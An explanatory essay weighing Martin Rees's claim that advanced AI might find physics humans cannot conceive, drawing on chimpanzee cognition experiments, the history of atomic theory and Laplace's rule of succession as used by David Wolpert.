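# Whether advanced AI could discover physics that humans cannot conceive, and the chimpanzee analogy

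## The claim that some physics is beyond human conception

Some scientists think that humans can never understand parts of physical reality, much as chimpanzees cannot understand atomic theory, but that later minds, probably machines, could. Philosophers have long debated the limits of knowledge, and progress in artificial intelligence has made the idea a practical matter, since an AI might one day be such a mind. The idea's best-known advocate is the British cosmologist Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, who has returned to it in columns, essays and lectures since 2010.

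Rees has changed both the animal in the comparison and what it fails to understand several times. In *We may never discover how the Universe ticks* (*The Times*, 31 May 2010), he suggested that a unified theory of physics or a full understanding of consciousness might be beyond human brains, "just as Einstein's ideas would baffle a chimpanzee". Gizmodo's *Are there phenomena in the universe that will always be beyond human comprehension?* reproduces the passage. He used almost the same sentence that December in the *New Statesman* article *In the beginning* (2010). By May 2012 he was using a monkey instead. "A monkey is unaware that atoms exist", he wrote in a passage reprinted in The Dish's *The Limits Of Our Understanding* (2012), and humans may likewise lack the brainpower to understand the deepest aspects of reality. *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding* (2014), whose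 title states the belief Rees argues against, says that non-human primates cannot understand Euclidean geometry. In *Black holes are simpler than forests and science has its limits* (2017), the monkey lacks the concepts of Darwinism and meteorology, and Rees adds that "some insights might have to await a post-human intelligence."

These sentences claim different things. A chimpanzee baffled by Einstein's ideas has met them and failed to follow them, whereas a monkey unaware of atoms has never met the idea. An insight that awaits a later intelligence might be one that people would follow easily once somebody found it. Rees has also given different answers about where the limit falls. In his 2010 column, he suggested a unified theory as a candidate. In 2012 he told the science writer Michael Brooks, in *The limits of knowledge*, that the limit would not be the unified theory, or necessarily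 anything that scientists are struggling with now, but "a problem we are not even aware of".

### Haldane's remark

The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane raised this idea long before Rees. In the title essay of *Possible Worlds* (1927), he suspected that the universe is stranger than people imagine, and even "queerer than we can suppose". He wrote this after imagining how the world might look to a thinking dog, a bee and a barnacle. Man, he wrote, is "only a little freer than a barnacle". In his view, natural selection confined human mental habits to those that helped people's ancestors survive, so people can think about one another and about inanimate objects, but very little else. He thought this explained why quantum mechanics surprises people, who insist on regarding an electron as a thing.

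Haldane may have meant something weaker than later readers have taken from him. In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), the physicist David Wolpert, who himself argues for a lasting human limit, concedes that early writers who used phrases like Haldane's often meant only that the universe is stranger than people can imagine with present science. As evidence he cites Haldane's prediction that man will one day look at existence from the point of view of non-human minds, which does not fit well with a permanent barrier. Haldane's essay partly supports this reading, since he also thought that people were just acquiring the rudiments of other ways of thinking. But a couple of sentences after the famous remark, he suspects that there are more things than *can* be dreamed of in any philosophy, and it is hard to read that "can" as "can at present". Haldane seems to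 have both suspected a limit and hoped to get round it, and he did not try to reconcile the two.

### Four claims in one

The thesis that a later mind might discover physics beyond human conception runs four claims together:

1. Important principles of nature remain unfound.
2. Some possible mind could find them.
3. Humans could not find them.
4. Humans could not understand them even if someone explained them.

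The last is the strong claim. An inconceivable principle, in this sense, is a truth about nature that humans could not represent or understand even with the explanation in front of them. The chimpanzee is a vivid comparison because it fails in every way at once. It did not discover quantum mechanics, and lessons would not help it understand the theory. Humans can fail in one way without failing in the others. For example, they might be unable to discover a principle but able to understand it once it is explained.

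In 1890, quantum mechanics was important but undiscovered. Brooks observes that little more than a century ago, nobody had any idea that the quantum world existed. Undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics every year.

A machine could also discover something that people have missed but could still grasp. Rees's essay in *Prospect* gives the example of superconductors, which carry electricity without loss but only when very cold. At normal pressure, the best one known when he wrote needed about minus 135 degrees Celsius. Computers are beginning to calculate the properties of millions of candidate materials far faster than anyone could test them. If a computer found a recipe for a superconductor that works at room temperature, Rees says, it would have done something that would earn a scientist a Nobel prize. A chemist could still read and follow that recipe.

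If the strength of gravity rose and fell very slightly every hundred million years, and left no trace that human instruments could pick up in the meantime, people would never find out. But an observer that lived long enough could time the cycle and tell them about it in one sentence that a schoolchild would understand. Evidence that a machine searches faster, calculates better or lasts longer than people therefore bears on what people can discover, and the strong claim that some physics is beyond human conception needs different evidence.

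Recent versions of the comparison often move from the claim that humans could not discover a theory to the claim that they could not understand it. In a talk reported by Physics World, the physicist Matthew Schwartz argued that machines can visualise higher-dimensional spaces, hold far more in memory and process more complex equations than people. He then suggested that humans may be incapable of understanding a theory of everything, just as cats will never understand chess. The advantages he listed would help a machine find such a theory, but they do not establish whether a physicist could follow it once it was written down.

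In *A conversation with Claude*, on his blog Noahpinion, Noah Smith comes closer to the strong claim. He argues that human science looks for patterns that compress into a short formula, but that nature may also contain stable, useful patterns too complex for anyone to hold in mind, perhaps in materials science and biology. His example is the large language model, since engineers got machines to use human language without writing down simple laws of how it works. Smith thinks an AI that found more such patterns could probably not communicate them to people, just as a dog will never understand quantum mechanics. But the obstacle he describes is mostly the size of the patterns. People who cannot hold a rule in their heads can still store it, run it on a computer and check its predictions, whereas a dog can do none of this with quantum mechanics.

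### Unknown, unknowable and inconceivable

Writers on the limits of science tend to group the unknown with the unknowable. Something unknown, as quantum mechanics was in 1890, has not been discovered yet, but nothing in principle prevents its discovery. Something is unknowable if the evidence is out of reach or no method yields an answer. Humans may still be able to conceive of things of either kind.

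What lies beyond the cosmic horizon is the standard example of something people cannot observe. Light from beyond about 46 billion light years has not had time to reach the Earth. Rees expects many more galaxies out there, and compares the boundary to the horizon around a ship in mid-ocean, which only marks the limit of the view. People can easily conceive of those galaxies, which are probably much like the ones in view.

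Some questions cannot be answered even though people understand them. The biologist Jerry Coyne told Brooks that nobody will ever know how life on Earth began, because the molecules involved left no fossils. Even creating life in a laboratory would show only one way it might have happened. In mathematics, Alan Turing proved that no single method can determine, for every computer program, whether that program will eventually stop. People understand both this question and why it has no general answer. The same limit would apply to a more intelligent mind that worked by computation.

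An idea that people cannot form might still concern things they can observe. Rees's monkey can see the stars and sits in the rain, so it has some of the data that astronomers and meteorologists started from, but it lacks the concepts. The examples all come from animals because nobody can give an example of an idea that humans are unable to form.

The word "conceive" also needs care, because people can often reason about what they cannot picture. Haldane illustrates this with barnacles that are fixed to a rock and can feel only what is within reach of their arms. Beyond that they see flat images, which they call visions. Barnacle mathematicians compare the directions in which several barnacles see the same vision to calculate a third coordinate for it. When that coordinate is close to zero, the vision corresponds to a real object. The mathematicians admit that nobody can imagine a three-dimensional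 world, and no barnacle takes it seriously, yet the theory works. These barnacles have representational access to the third dimension, meaning that they can state, use and test a correct theory of it. They lack intuitive understanding, which would let them see why the theory holds and what follows from it without working through every step. When Richard Feynman said that nobody understands quantum mechanics, he presumably meant intuitive understanding, since physicists calculate with the theory every day.

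Rees uses the same distinction to answer the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that people can understand anything that has an explanation. Rees replies that people can calculate a thing without gaining any real insight into it. His example is the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate figure that a few lines of instructions generate. He is right that nobody given only the instructions could visualise the figure as they visualise a circle, which shows how limited human visualisation is. But mathematicians define the Mandelbrot set, draw it and prove theorems about it, so it is hardly an example of something beyond human conception. A principle would be inconceivable only if people also lacked representational access to it.

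### Laws, emergent principles and superintelligence

Principles that humans cannot conceive could be fundamental or emergent. A fundamental law governs the basic constituents of matter. Examples include the equations of quantum field theory, the mathematical framework that describes particles and most of the forces between them. An emergent principle is a regularity that appears only in systems of many parts and is hard to deduce from the fundamental laws. Superconductivity and protein folding are examples. Rees gives the example of breaking waves. Mathematicians who study them treat water as a continuous fluid rather than as a collection of H2O molecules, and use concepts such as viscosity and turbulence. He argues that even a computer that solved the quantum equations for every atom in the wave would not give them the understanding they want.

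Rees writes in the *New Statesman* essay that physicists may never understand the bedrock of space and time because the mathematics is too hard, but he expects the study of very complex systems, above all the human brain, to reach a limit first. These two doubts need separate arguments, because someone who knew every fundamental law would still have to find the emergent principles, and it might be possible to understand waves very well without understanding the fundamental laws.

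A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. In a *Telegraph* essay excerpted in Afflictor's *It Won't Be The Minds Of Humans, But Those Of Machines*, Rees predicts that in the far future such machines will understand the cosmos most fully, with insights as far beyond human imagining as string theory is beyond a mouse's. But explaining is also an intellectual task, so a superintelligence would presumably do it better than the best human teachers. To that extent, superintelligence makes the strong claim harder to defend. It would widen the gap between what machines and people can discover, but it would also improve people's chances of learning the results.

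### What the strong claim requires

Rees calls his view a hunch. Anyone who asserts the strong claim outright must hold both that there is a true principle people lack and that some physically possible mind could grasp it. If no mind could grasp the principle, the limit would not be specific to humans. Rees also suspects that neither brains nor machines can ever know everything about themselves, which, if true, is a limit on minds in general.

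The obstacle must also persist despite every external aid: writing, mathematics, instruments, computers and other people. In *Prospect*, Rees speaks of truths that may be too complex for "unaided human brains". Such truths almost certainly exist, since nobody does modern physics unaided. The announcement of his Romanes Lecture, on the University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* page, refers instead to concepts that human brains "(even computer-aided)" cannot grasp, and this stronger claim is the one that needs defending.

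The teaching must also fail because the built-in structure of the human mind prevents it from forming the necessary concepts, not just because they are unfamiliar. The particle physicist Daniel Whiteson, in an article reposted by SoylentNews, imagines aliens whose physics works as well as ours but rests on concepts that people would struggle to recognise. Physicists also struggled with quantum mechanics in the 1920s, but they learned it. A long run of failure doesn't settle the matter either. In *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, Sabine Hossenfelder (2010) distinguishes progress that the laws of nature forbid from progress that is impossible in practice or just not possible yet. She argues that nobody can ever be certain which of these they face, because every proof of impossibility rests on a theory that might be wrong, and decades without success show only that nobody has succeeded so far.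 She applies this to the brain's finite capacity too, and adds that evolution or design might improve the brain. However, the strong claim could be well supported without being certain.

Support for the claim would have to be indirect, because anyone who stated an inconceivable principle intelligibly would show that it was conceivable. One could argue from the limits of other animals, or from what is known of minds and computation. The most direct evidence would come from a machine that reliably predicted and built things using its own theory, but could not teach that theory to people. It would have to have tried every means of teaching, with able students who had spent their careers on the theory and had all the computers they wanted.

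## What chimpanzees lack, and what made the human difference

Nobody appears to have tried to teach atomic theory to a chimpanzee. The argument that a chimpanzee could not learn it is based on experiments with simpler things that chimpanzees also cannot see, such as weight, support and the thoughts of others. Psychologists still disagree about what these experiments show, and about what gave humans the abilities that chimpanzees seem to lack.

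### Tools, traps and weight

The American comparative psychologist Daniel Povinelli ran a long series of such experiments at a laboratory in Louisiana. *A Skeptic’s Progress* (Allen, 2002) reviews his book on the first 27, all with the same seven chimpanzees. In one, the animals could drag food towards themselves with either a rigid rake or a rake with floppy arms. At the start of each trial, an experimenter spent 15 seconds showing the animal, in an exaggerated way, which rake was stiff and which was not. Over eight trials, the chimpanzees chose the floppy rake as often as the rigid one. One animal, Jadine, chose the rigid rake every time, but the researchers remembered that she was afraid of rubber snakes. They gave her two new rakes, each with one rigid arm and one floppy arm. With the food next to the rigid arm of one and the floppy arm of the other, she chose no better than chance.

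The trap tube tests whether an animal understands that unsupported things fall. Food lies inside a clear tube that has a hole in the middle, with a small cup below it. The animal has to push the food out with a stick, and if it pushes from the wrong end, the food drops into the cup. Once an animal has learned to avoid the trap, the experimenter turns the tube over so that the hole is on top and can't catch anything. *Darwin's mistake* (Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, 2008) reviews the results. One capuchin monkey out of four learned to avoid the trap, after about 90 trials. Three of Povinelli's seven chimpanzees learned to avoid it as young adults, the quickest within 100 trials. With the tube upside down, the successful monkey still avoided the hole, and none of the chimpanzees seemed to notice that the trap no longer mattered.

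Povinelli then ran more than 30 experiments on weight, which chimpanzees feel whenever they lift something. Buckner's *In Search of Balance* reports mixed results. The chimpanzees could learn to sort objects into heavy and light by lifting them. In one sorting task this took between 390 and 1,562 trials, and one animal had still not learned after 2,422. They had more trouble using an object's weight to predict its effect on other objects. They usually learned in the end, for example, to roll a heavy ball instead of a light one down a ramp to knock an apple loose. But they learned slowly, or failed when the experimenters changed the set-up, for instance by hiding the collision behind a screen. Children passed several of the same tests by the age of five.

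Povinelli concluded that chimpanzees reason very well about what they can perceive but know "very little (if anything)" about what is unobservable in principle. Penn and his co-authors extend this to animals in general. In their view, only humans explain events by hidden causes and see that two relations are alike even when the things related look different. Even preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse. In Buckner's example from chemistry, burning, rusting and metabolism look nothing alike, but a chemist explains all three as oxidation. Atomic theory depends on this ability throughout.

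Penn and colleagues cite an experiment that compared two baboons with two people. Both species learned to match displays of 16 icons, so that if the icons in the sample were all alike, the right answer was another display of icons that were all alike. When the experimenters cut the sample to two icons, the people did almost as well as before. The baboons still succeeded when the two icons were the same but fell to chance when they were different. Apparently the baboons had been judging how varied a display looked, and two different icons look only slightly more varied than two identical ones.

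### Objections to the tests

The design of the tests may explain some of the failures. *Chimpanzees Solve the Trap Problem When the Confound of Tool-Use is Removed* (Seed, Call and colleagues, 2009) reports that all eight chimpanzees tested learned to avoid a trap, in 40 to 100 trials, when they could solve the problem without a tool. The upside-down tube is also a doubtful test, because an animal loses nothing by avoiding a harmless hole. When researchers showed 19 adults a diagram of a similar problem, in which the hole could not catch the reward, 15 chose the side without the hole, so the test would wrongly imply that they did not understand gravity.

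Povinelli's chimpanzees may also have been unusual. They grew up together without adults, in an enclosure of concrete and chain-link, and Allen doubts that findings about them apply to wild chimpanzees, who spend years watching their elders use tools. Wild chimpanzees seem to choose hammer stones partly by weight, and to consider how far they must carry the stone and how hard the nuts are. Povinelli replies that to do this they need only remember how much effort a stone takes to lift.

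A similar dispute concerns an experiment with a balance. Daniel Hanus and Josep Call hid food in one of two cups on a beam, and their chimpanzees searched the lower cup first. When an experimenter had pushed the cup down by hand, they showed no such preference, which suggests that they connected the tilt with the weight of the food. Povinelli suspected that they were following a simpler rule, that dropped food is found low down. He put a grape in one cup and a lead weight in the other, and his chimpanzees kept choosing the lower cup for 16 trials, although it always held the lead. But Buckner points out that these chimpanzees had never seen two cups that both held something, and may have assumed that the higher one was empty.

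Children do not always do better than chimpanzees. Penn and his co-authors cite work in which three-year-olds solved the trap tube after a few trials, but *Learning from other's mistakes?* (Horner and Whiten, 2007) reports that three- and four-year-olds found it difficult. *Comparing the Performances of Apes (Gorilla gorilla, Pan troglodytes, Pongo pygmaeus)* (2011) describes a task in which the only way to reach a peanut at the bottom of a tube is to add water until it floats up. Nine of 24 sanctuary chimpanzees added water, and five of them got the peanut. Four-year-olds failed, and about half of the six- and eight-year-olds succeeded.

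Chimpanzees' weakness at transfer, or applying a lesson to a problem that looks different, holds up best against these objections. Only one of Seed's eight chimpanzees carried the solution over to two tasks with no visual cue in common. Martin-Ordas, Call and Colmenares (2008), in *Tubes, tables and traps*, found that great apes could solve two trap problems that worked the same way, but success on one did not help them with the other.

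Povinelli has become less confident that experiments can settle whether chimpanzees have ideas about unseen forces. In *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?*, Povinelli (2020) argues that an animal with such ideas would also need ideas about what it perceives, and that ideas about what it perceives are enough to explain every result so far. A chimpanzee that passes a test may therefore have no notion of force. Buckner objects that Povinelli sets the standard for a concept of weight so high that people do not fully meet it. Even undergraduates who score well in algebra judge an equation differently when the spacing between its symbols changes.

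### Memory and changes of mind

Chimpanzees do well on some tests that might seem closer to what makes a scientist. Inoue and Matsuzawa, in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), taught six chimpanzees to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. They then flashed five numerals in scattered positions and replaced them with white squares, which the subject had to touch in the order of the hidden numerals. A random guess would be right once in 120 attempts. The numerals stayed visible for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds, the shortest being too brief for the eyes to move around the screen.

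The researchers compared two of the chimpanzees with nine university students. According to Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown*, the students and a young chimpanzee named Ayumu were both right about 80 per cent of the time with the longest display. With the shortest, the students fell to about 40 per cent, while Ayumu stayed close to 80. But Ayumu had practised for many sessions and the students had not practised at all. Two people matched Ayumu after other researchers gave them enough practice, and two trained students in another laboratory did substantially better than he had. Chimpanzees probably do not have better memories of this kind than people, but Ayumu's score suggests that a lack of quick visual memory is not what keeps them from physics.

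Chimpanzees can also take account of evidence that they were wrong. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, Jones and Call (2024) hid food in one of two cups, let chimpanzees choose, and then offered them a smaller but certain reward instead. The chimpanzees accepted it more often when they had not seen where the food went. When the experimenters gave them information about the other cup, they changed their choices to fit.

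Cathal O'Madagain and colleagues tested how apes and children respond when two pieces of evidence conflict. The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (2024) describes their apparatus, a pair of boxes with lenses in the windows that could make the larger reward look smaller from another side. Apes and five-year-old children who saw this second view looked in from above before making their final choice. *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* (2022) reports that the apes cared more about conflicting physical evidence, and young children more about a partner who disagreed.

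In 2025, Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues went further by giving chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary a weak clue that food was in one box and a strong clue that it was in another. The chimpanzees tended to switch boxes when the stronger clue came second and to keep their first choice when it came first. They also reconsidered when they learned that a clue was misleading, for example when they found that a stone had made the rattling noise in a box. So chimpanzees can weigh reasons for a belief about where food is, and a general indifference to evidence is less likely to explain their failures with tools.

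Penn and his colleagues also held that no animal had shown an understanding of what others believe. Later work has weakened that claim. *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks* (2017) discusses an experiment that tracked the eyes of about 40 apes as they watched a person search for an object while mistaken about where it was. Of the 29 that looked at either possible location, most looked first where the person wrongly expected to find the object. Apes may therefore represent at least one kind of thing they cannot see, although looking in the right direction is far from being able to reason about beliefs in general.

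### Apes and two-year-olds on the same tests

Most of these studies test one skill in a few animals. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each participant spent three to five hours on them over several days. The children had been talking for about a year but had not started school. If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should have done better on every task. If humans have evolved special skills for learning from one another, children of that age should have done better mainly on the social tasks.

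| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind (others' goals and gaze) | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Children and chimpanzees both scored 68 per cent overall on the physical tasks, but on the social tasks the children scored 74 per cent and the chimpanzees 36 per cent. The widest gap was in social learning, where participants watched somebody solve a simple but not obvious problem and then tried to solve it themselves.

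Chimpanzees and children had equal scores for causality overall, but they did well on different tasks. Chimpanzees were much better at using a stick to pull in a reward that was out of reach, with 74 per cent succeeding against 23 per cent of the children. The children were better at the three causal tasks that required a judgement before acting. For instance, they could tell from a noise where a reward was hidden 85 per cent of the time, against 61 per cent for chimpanzees. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that their results could also mean that humans are distinctive in understanding hidden causes of all kinds, including other people's thoughts and goals. That would bring their findings close to those of Penn and his co-authors.

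The apes may also have done badly on the social tasks because a human ran them. The researchers reply that earlier studies with the same tasks found no significant difference when apes dealt with their own species, and that the children were shyer than the apes with new people and objects. Age is a more serious limit, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children still had most of their mental development ahead of them. The results show where human development begins to diverge, but not whether a larger brain makes people better at physical reasoning later on.

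### Three explanations of the human difference

**A new kind of thought.** Penn and his colleagues think that human minds represent relations in a way that other animals' minds do not. Their main evidence is that animals fail in a similar way on very different tasks, from matching pictures to using tools, which suggests that the failures share a cause. Language is the most popular explanation for the difference. Words for relations help young children see analogies, and reasoning about large numbers seems to require number words. But Penn and his colleagues argue that neither language alone nor the ability to understand other minds is enough to explain the difference. A difference in understanding other minds would not account for apes' trouble with physical causes.

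If Penn and his co-authors are right, a further step above humans might require another change in how a mind represents things, which a larger human brain would not supply. This explanation best fits the strong claim that some physics is beyond human conception. However, they describe the human ability as an approximation to a physical symbol system, which builds structures out of symbols and transforms them according to rules. Humans come closer to such a system than other animals do, and a digital computer comes closer still. The next step on that scale would be a mind that makes fewer mistakes with long chains of relations, which people can already follow slowly on paper. Their account does not rule out a third kind of mind beyond the symbolic kind, but it gives no reason to expect one.

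Human brains are roughly three times as large as those of the other great apes, and they have about as many neurons as one would expect in a primate brain of that size. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues count neurons by dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei in the resulting liquid. They found that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, including about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that is heavily involved in reasoning. They estimate that a chimpanzee brain has about 28 billion, including between six and seven billion in the cortex. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, and its cortex has fewer than six billion.

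Neuron counts cannot be the whole explanation, since the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex by one estimate, more than twice the human number. Herrmann's results also count against a simple version of this explanation, at least for young children. However, Suddendorf (2008), in a commentary on Penn and his co-authors, attributes the apparent difference in kind between humans and apes to the extinction of all the closely related hominids. He also calls it premature to trace the difference to one trait.

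On this view, a larger mind should understand more than a human one, and perhaps much more. A person has only about two and a half times as many cortical neurons as a chimpanzee, so one might expect another increase of that size to bring another large gain in understanding. But nobody knows how understanding grows with the number of neurons, and two species provide only one comparison. The same increase might instead produce a mind that does what people do, only faster and while considering more at once.

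**Culture that accumulates.** The third explanation is that people know so much because each generation starts from what the last one worked out. The psychologists Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy think that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would, as an adult, reason not very differently from other great apes. Penn and his co-authors quote them in order to disagree. Nobody can run the desert island experiment, but history provides some support for Tomasello and Rakoczy's view. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that roughly the same genes that let people chip handaxes later let them invent nuclear reactors.

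Chimpanzees have culture, since groups differ in their techniques and young animals learn from older ones. The usual view is that they do not build on it, and *The parietal lobe evolution and the emergence of material culture* (2022) repeats that only humans continually improve their tools. Two studies published in 2024 make that distinction less clear. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 sanctuary chimpanzees in Zambia a puzzle box that released peanuts if an animal fetched a wooden ball, held a drawer open, put the ball in and pushed the drawer shut. None worked this out in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and over the next three months 14 others learned the skill. Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues compared the genes and tools of wild populations, and found the most complex sets of tools where migration had linked populations. This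 fits the idea that techniques spread and build up, but the evidence is indirect, since nobody watched the techniques develop.

Chimpanzees can thus learn from others what they would not invent, which is part of what an accumulating culture needs. They have not shown that they can build on what they learn repeatedly, as people have, until no individual could reinvent the result. If culture made the human difference, the next step above humans might be a society of minds that share and store what they learn much better than people do, and it could make discoveries far faster. But if learning from others is the central human skill, as this explanation implies, people would have a good chance of understanding what the society finds, even if no one could learn all of it in a lifetime.

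These explanations can all be true. A larger brain may have made relational thought possible, and culture may then have given people more to apply it to. The evidence does not yet show how much each contributed, so we cannot infer from human evolution how far the next kind of mind would surpass humans.

### People and atoms before 1900

Rees's monkey does not know that atoms exist, but neither did most people who have ever lived. The Greek philosophers Leucippus and Democritus proposed in the fifth century BC that matter consists of indivisible particles moving in empty space. They could not test this, and for more than two thousand years the idea remained a speculation that most philosophers rejected.

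Chemistry provided the first good evidence for atoms. In the early 1800s, John Dalton noticed that when two elements form more than one compound, the weights of one that combine with a fixed weight of the other are in simple ratios. Twelve grams of carbon combine with 16 grams of oxygen to make carbon monoxide, and with exactly twice as much to make carbon dioxide, as one would expect if each carbon atom joins with either one oxygen atom or two. Later in the century, James Clerk Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann explained the behaviour of gases by the motion of their molecules. Yet as late as 1900, the physicist Ernst Mach and the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who both knew this work well, regarded atoms as a useful fiction at best.

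In 1905, Albert Einstein showed how to count molecules that nobody could see. Tiny grains in water jiggle about under a microscope, and he explained this as the effect of uneven blows from water molecules. He calculated that in a time *t* a grain's average squared displacement in one direction should be

*RTt* / (3π*ηaN*),

where *R* is the gas constant, *T* the temperature, *η* the viscosity of the water and *a* the radius of the grain. *N* is the number of molecules in a mole, a standard amount of a substance (18 grams of water, for example). An experimenter can measure everything except *N*, and so can solve for it.

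The French physicist Jean Perrin made these measurements from 1908 onwards, using grains of gamboge, a yellow resin. He also used a second method, based on the way air gets thinner with height. Gravity pulls air molecules down while their motion scatters them upwards, and heavier particles thin out faster. Oxygen falls to half its density in about five kilometres. Perrin counted his grains at different depths under the microscope, and in one experiment their number halved about every 30 micrometres. Allowing for the buoyancy of the water, each grain so weighed more than a hundred million times as much as an oxygen molecule. He could work out the weight of a grain, and from that the weight of a molecule. Both methods gave a value for *N* of about 7 × 10²³, not far from the modern 6.02 × 10²³. Quite different methods based on radioactivity and the colour of the sky gave similar values. Ostwald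 accepted in 1909 that atoms were real.

People could state the idea of atoms about 2,300 years before they could test it. They lacked evidence, along with the instruments and mathematics that made the evidence usable. An alien who visited in 1800 and found that nobody could prove atoms exist would have been wrong to conclude that humans could not understand them.

The fact that chimpanzees have never thought of atoms is therefore not enough to show that they are *unable* to understand them. The best evidence comes from cases where chimpanzees had the experience and teaching they needed and still failed, while young children succeeded. Weight is partly such a case, because chimpanzees handle heavy and light things all their lives, and Povinelli's animals had hundreds of trials in which to learn what follows from the difference. Numbers are another, and they matter here because Dalton's argument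 for atoms needs ratios. Inoue and Matsuzawa began teaching their chimpanzees the numerals 1 to 9 in 2004, and *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* (2023) reports on sequences that went up to 19. Even with the numerals in full view, the chimpanzees had difficulty touching five of them in order when some had two digits.

Nobody may have found the right way to teach chimpanzees yet. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, points out that psychologists do not yet know which early experiences lead children to think about relations, and that animals given those experiences might get further than they have so far. To understand atomic theory, though, chimpanzees would have to accept that water consists of parts that nobody can see, use those parts to explain things as different as rust and fire, and learn most of this from what people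 say. They have trouble with simpler versions of each of these steps, so they very likely cannot understand atomic theory, although the evidence is indirect and no single experiment proves it.

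## Inferring a human limit from the limits of other species

Even if chimpanzees cannot understand atomic theory, humans need not have a similar limit. Chimpanzees are only one species, and humans may differ from them in the respect that matters. Wolpert tries to strengthen the inference by considering every species at once. An excerpt from the popular version of his essay, on the Santa Fe Institute's website, begins with his dog. The dog can sit on command and fetch a ball, but Wolpert suspects it cannot imagine that people made its food can out of rocks, or that machines made the same way leave the white lines in the sky. The dog also has no obvious way to learn that it lacks these ideas, and Wolpert wonders whether people are in the same position.

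### Brains, survival and new abilities

The argument starts from the fact that a human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest. An animal that used energy on mental abilities it did not need would tend to lose out to rivals that used it to grow or breed. Natural selection should therefore leave each species with roughly the mental abilities its way of life requires, and hunter-gatherers did not need a theory of space and time.

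Yet people did work out relativity. Wolpert recognises the problem and asks why mathematicians and physicists can now do so much more than people needed to do to survive before the Holocene, the warm period that began about 11,700 years ago. He points to a feedback loop in which people invent external aids such as writing, think better with them, and then invent better ones. But if external aids took people from tracking antelope to general relativity, we can infer little from the needs of hunter-gatherers about where people will have to stop. The resources that thinking uses are a good reason to expect a limit on unaided brains, but hardly anyone disputes that limit.

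Wolpert also considers how the range of mental abilities across all living species has changed over time. It has grown enormously since all life was single-celled. For most of that history, no creature could have had the thoughts that people have now, and it would be a coincidence if the growth had ended with us. This is a fair reason to expect later minds to have abilities that people lack. However, people can often understand an ability without having it. For example, biologists have worked out how bats echolocate, though they cannot do it themselves.

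### Laplace's rule of succession

Wolpert makes a statistical argument too. He gives each species one bit, a yes or a no, for whether its mind falls short of what science requires, and appeals to a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. As Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, states it, if an event has occurred *n* times in succession, the probability that it will occur again is

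(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

The rule assumes that the event has a fixed but unknown chance *p* on every trial, that the trials are independent, and that before the first trial every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* occurrences in a row is *p*ⁿ. Averaged over all values of *p*, that chance is 1/(*n* + 1). The average chance of *n* + 1 in a row is 1/(*n* + 2), and dividing the second average by the first gives the rule. The probability that the event occurs on the next trial is 1/2 before any trials, 2/3 after one occurrence and 11/12 after ten in a row. Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. He took history to go back 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to one.

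In Wolpert's case, each species is a trial, and the event is that its mind cannot grasp some part of reality. Biologists have described more than a million animal species. If a million species all have such a limit, the rule gives a probability of 1,000,001/1,000,002 that the next species, our own, has one too, leaving about a one-in-a-million chance that humans are the exception.

That figure depends heavily on which species one counts. Most of the million are insects. If one counts only the seven other living species of great ape, the probability that humans are limited falls to 8/9.

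The estimate also depends on the starting assumption. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the rule begins at even odds, which is usually too high for an event that has never happened. The post recommends basing the first estimate on comparable cases or common sense. If the rule is adapted to start with a one in 100 chance that a species has no limit, then after seven apes with limits, the chance for humans is one in 107. This correction supports Wolpert's argument, since a mind that could grasp everything would be unprecedented.

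The assumptions behind the rule make humans almost certainly limited, but they can also make it likely that some later mind is not. Zabell gives the formula for a finite population of *N* cases. If the first *n* all have some feature, the probability that all *N* have it is (*n* + 1)/(*N* + 1). Suppose that a million species have limits and that nine million further minds will one day exist. The probability that all ten million have limits is then only about one in ten.

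Haldane, who suspected that the universe is queerer than we can suppose, proposed a different version of the rule, which reserves some of the starting probability for a law with no exceptions (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023, *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*). If we start with even odds that every possible mind is limited, a million limited species make that almost certain, and a later mind without limits becomes very unlikely. The same million species therefore support opposite predictions about machines, depending on what we assumed before looking at them.

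A more basic difficulty is that the rule treats species as exchangeable, meaning that the probability of a sequence of results stays the same whatever their order. Balls drawn at random from an urn meet this condition. Species hardly do, because they inherit their brains from common ancestors, so a thousand related beetles provide much less evidence than a thousand independent cases would. We also know in advance that only humans have developed language and science. If none of a million other species can write, the rule makes it almost certain that humans cannot write either. The rule fails here because humans have language and science, which the others lack. Counting those species cannot settle whether language and science also free humans from limits on what they can conceive, which is the point in dispute.

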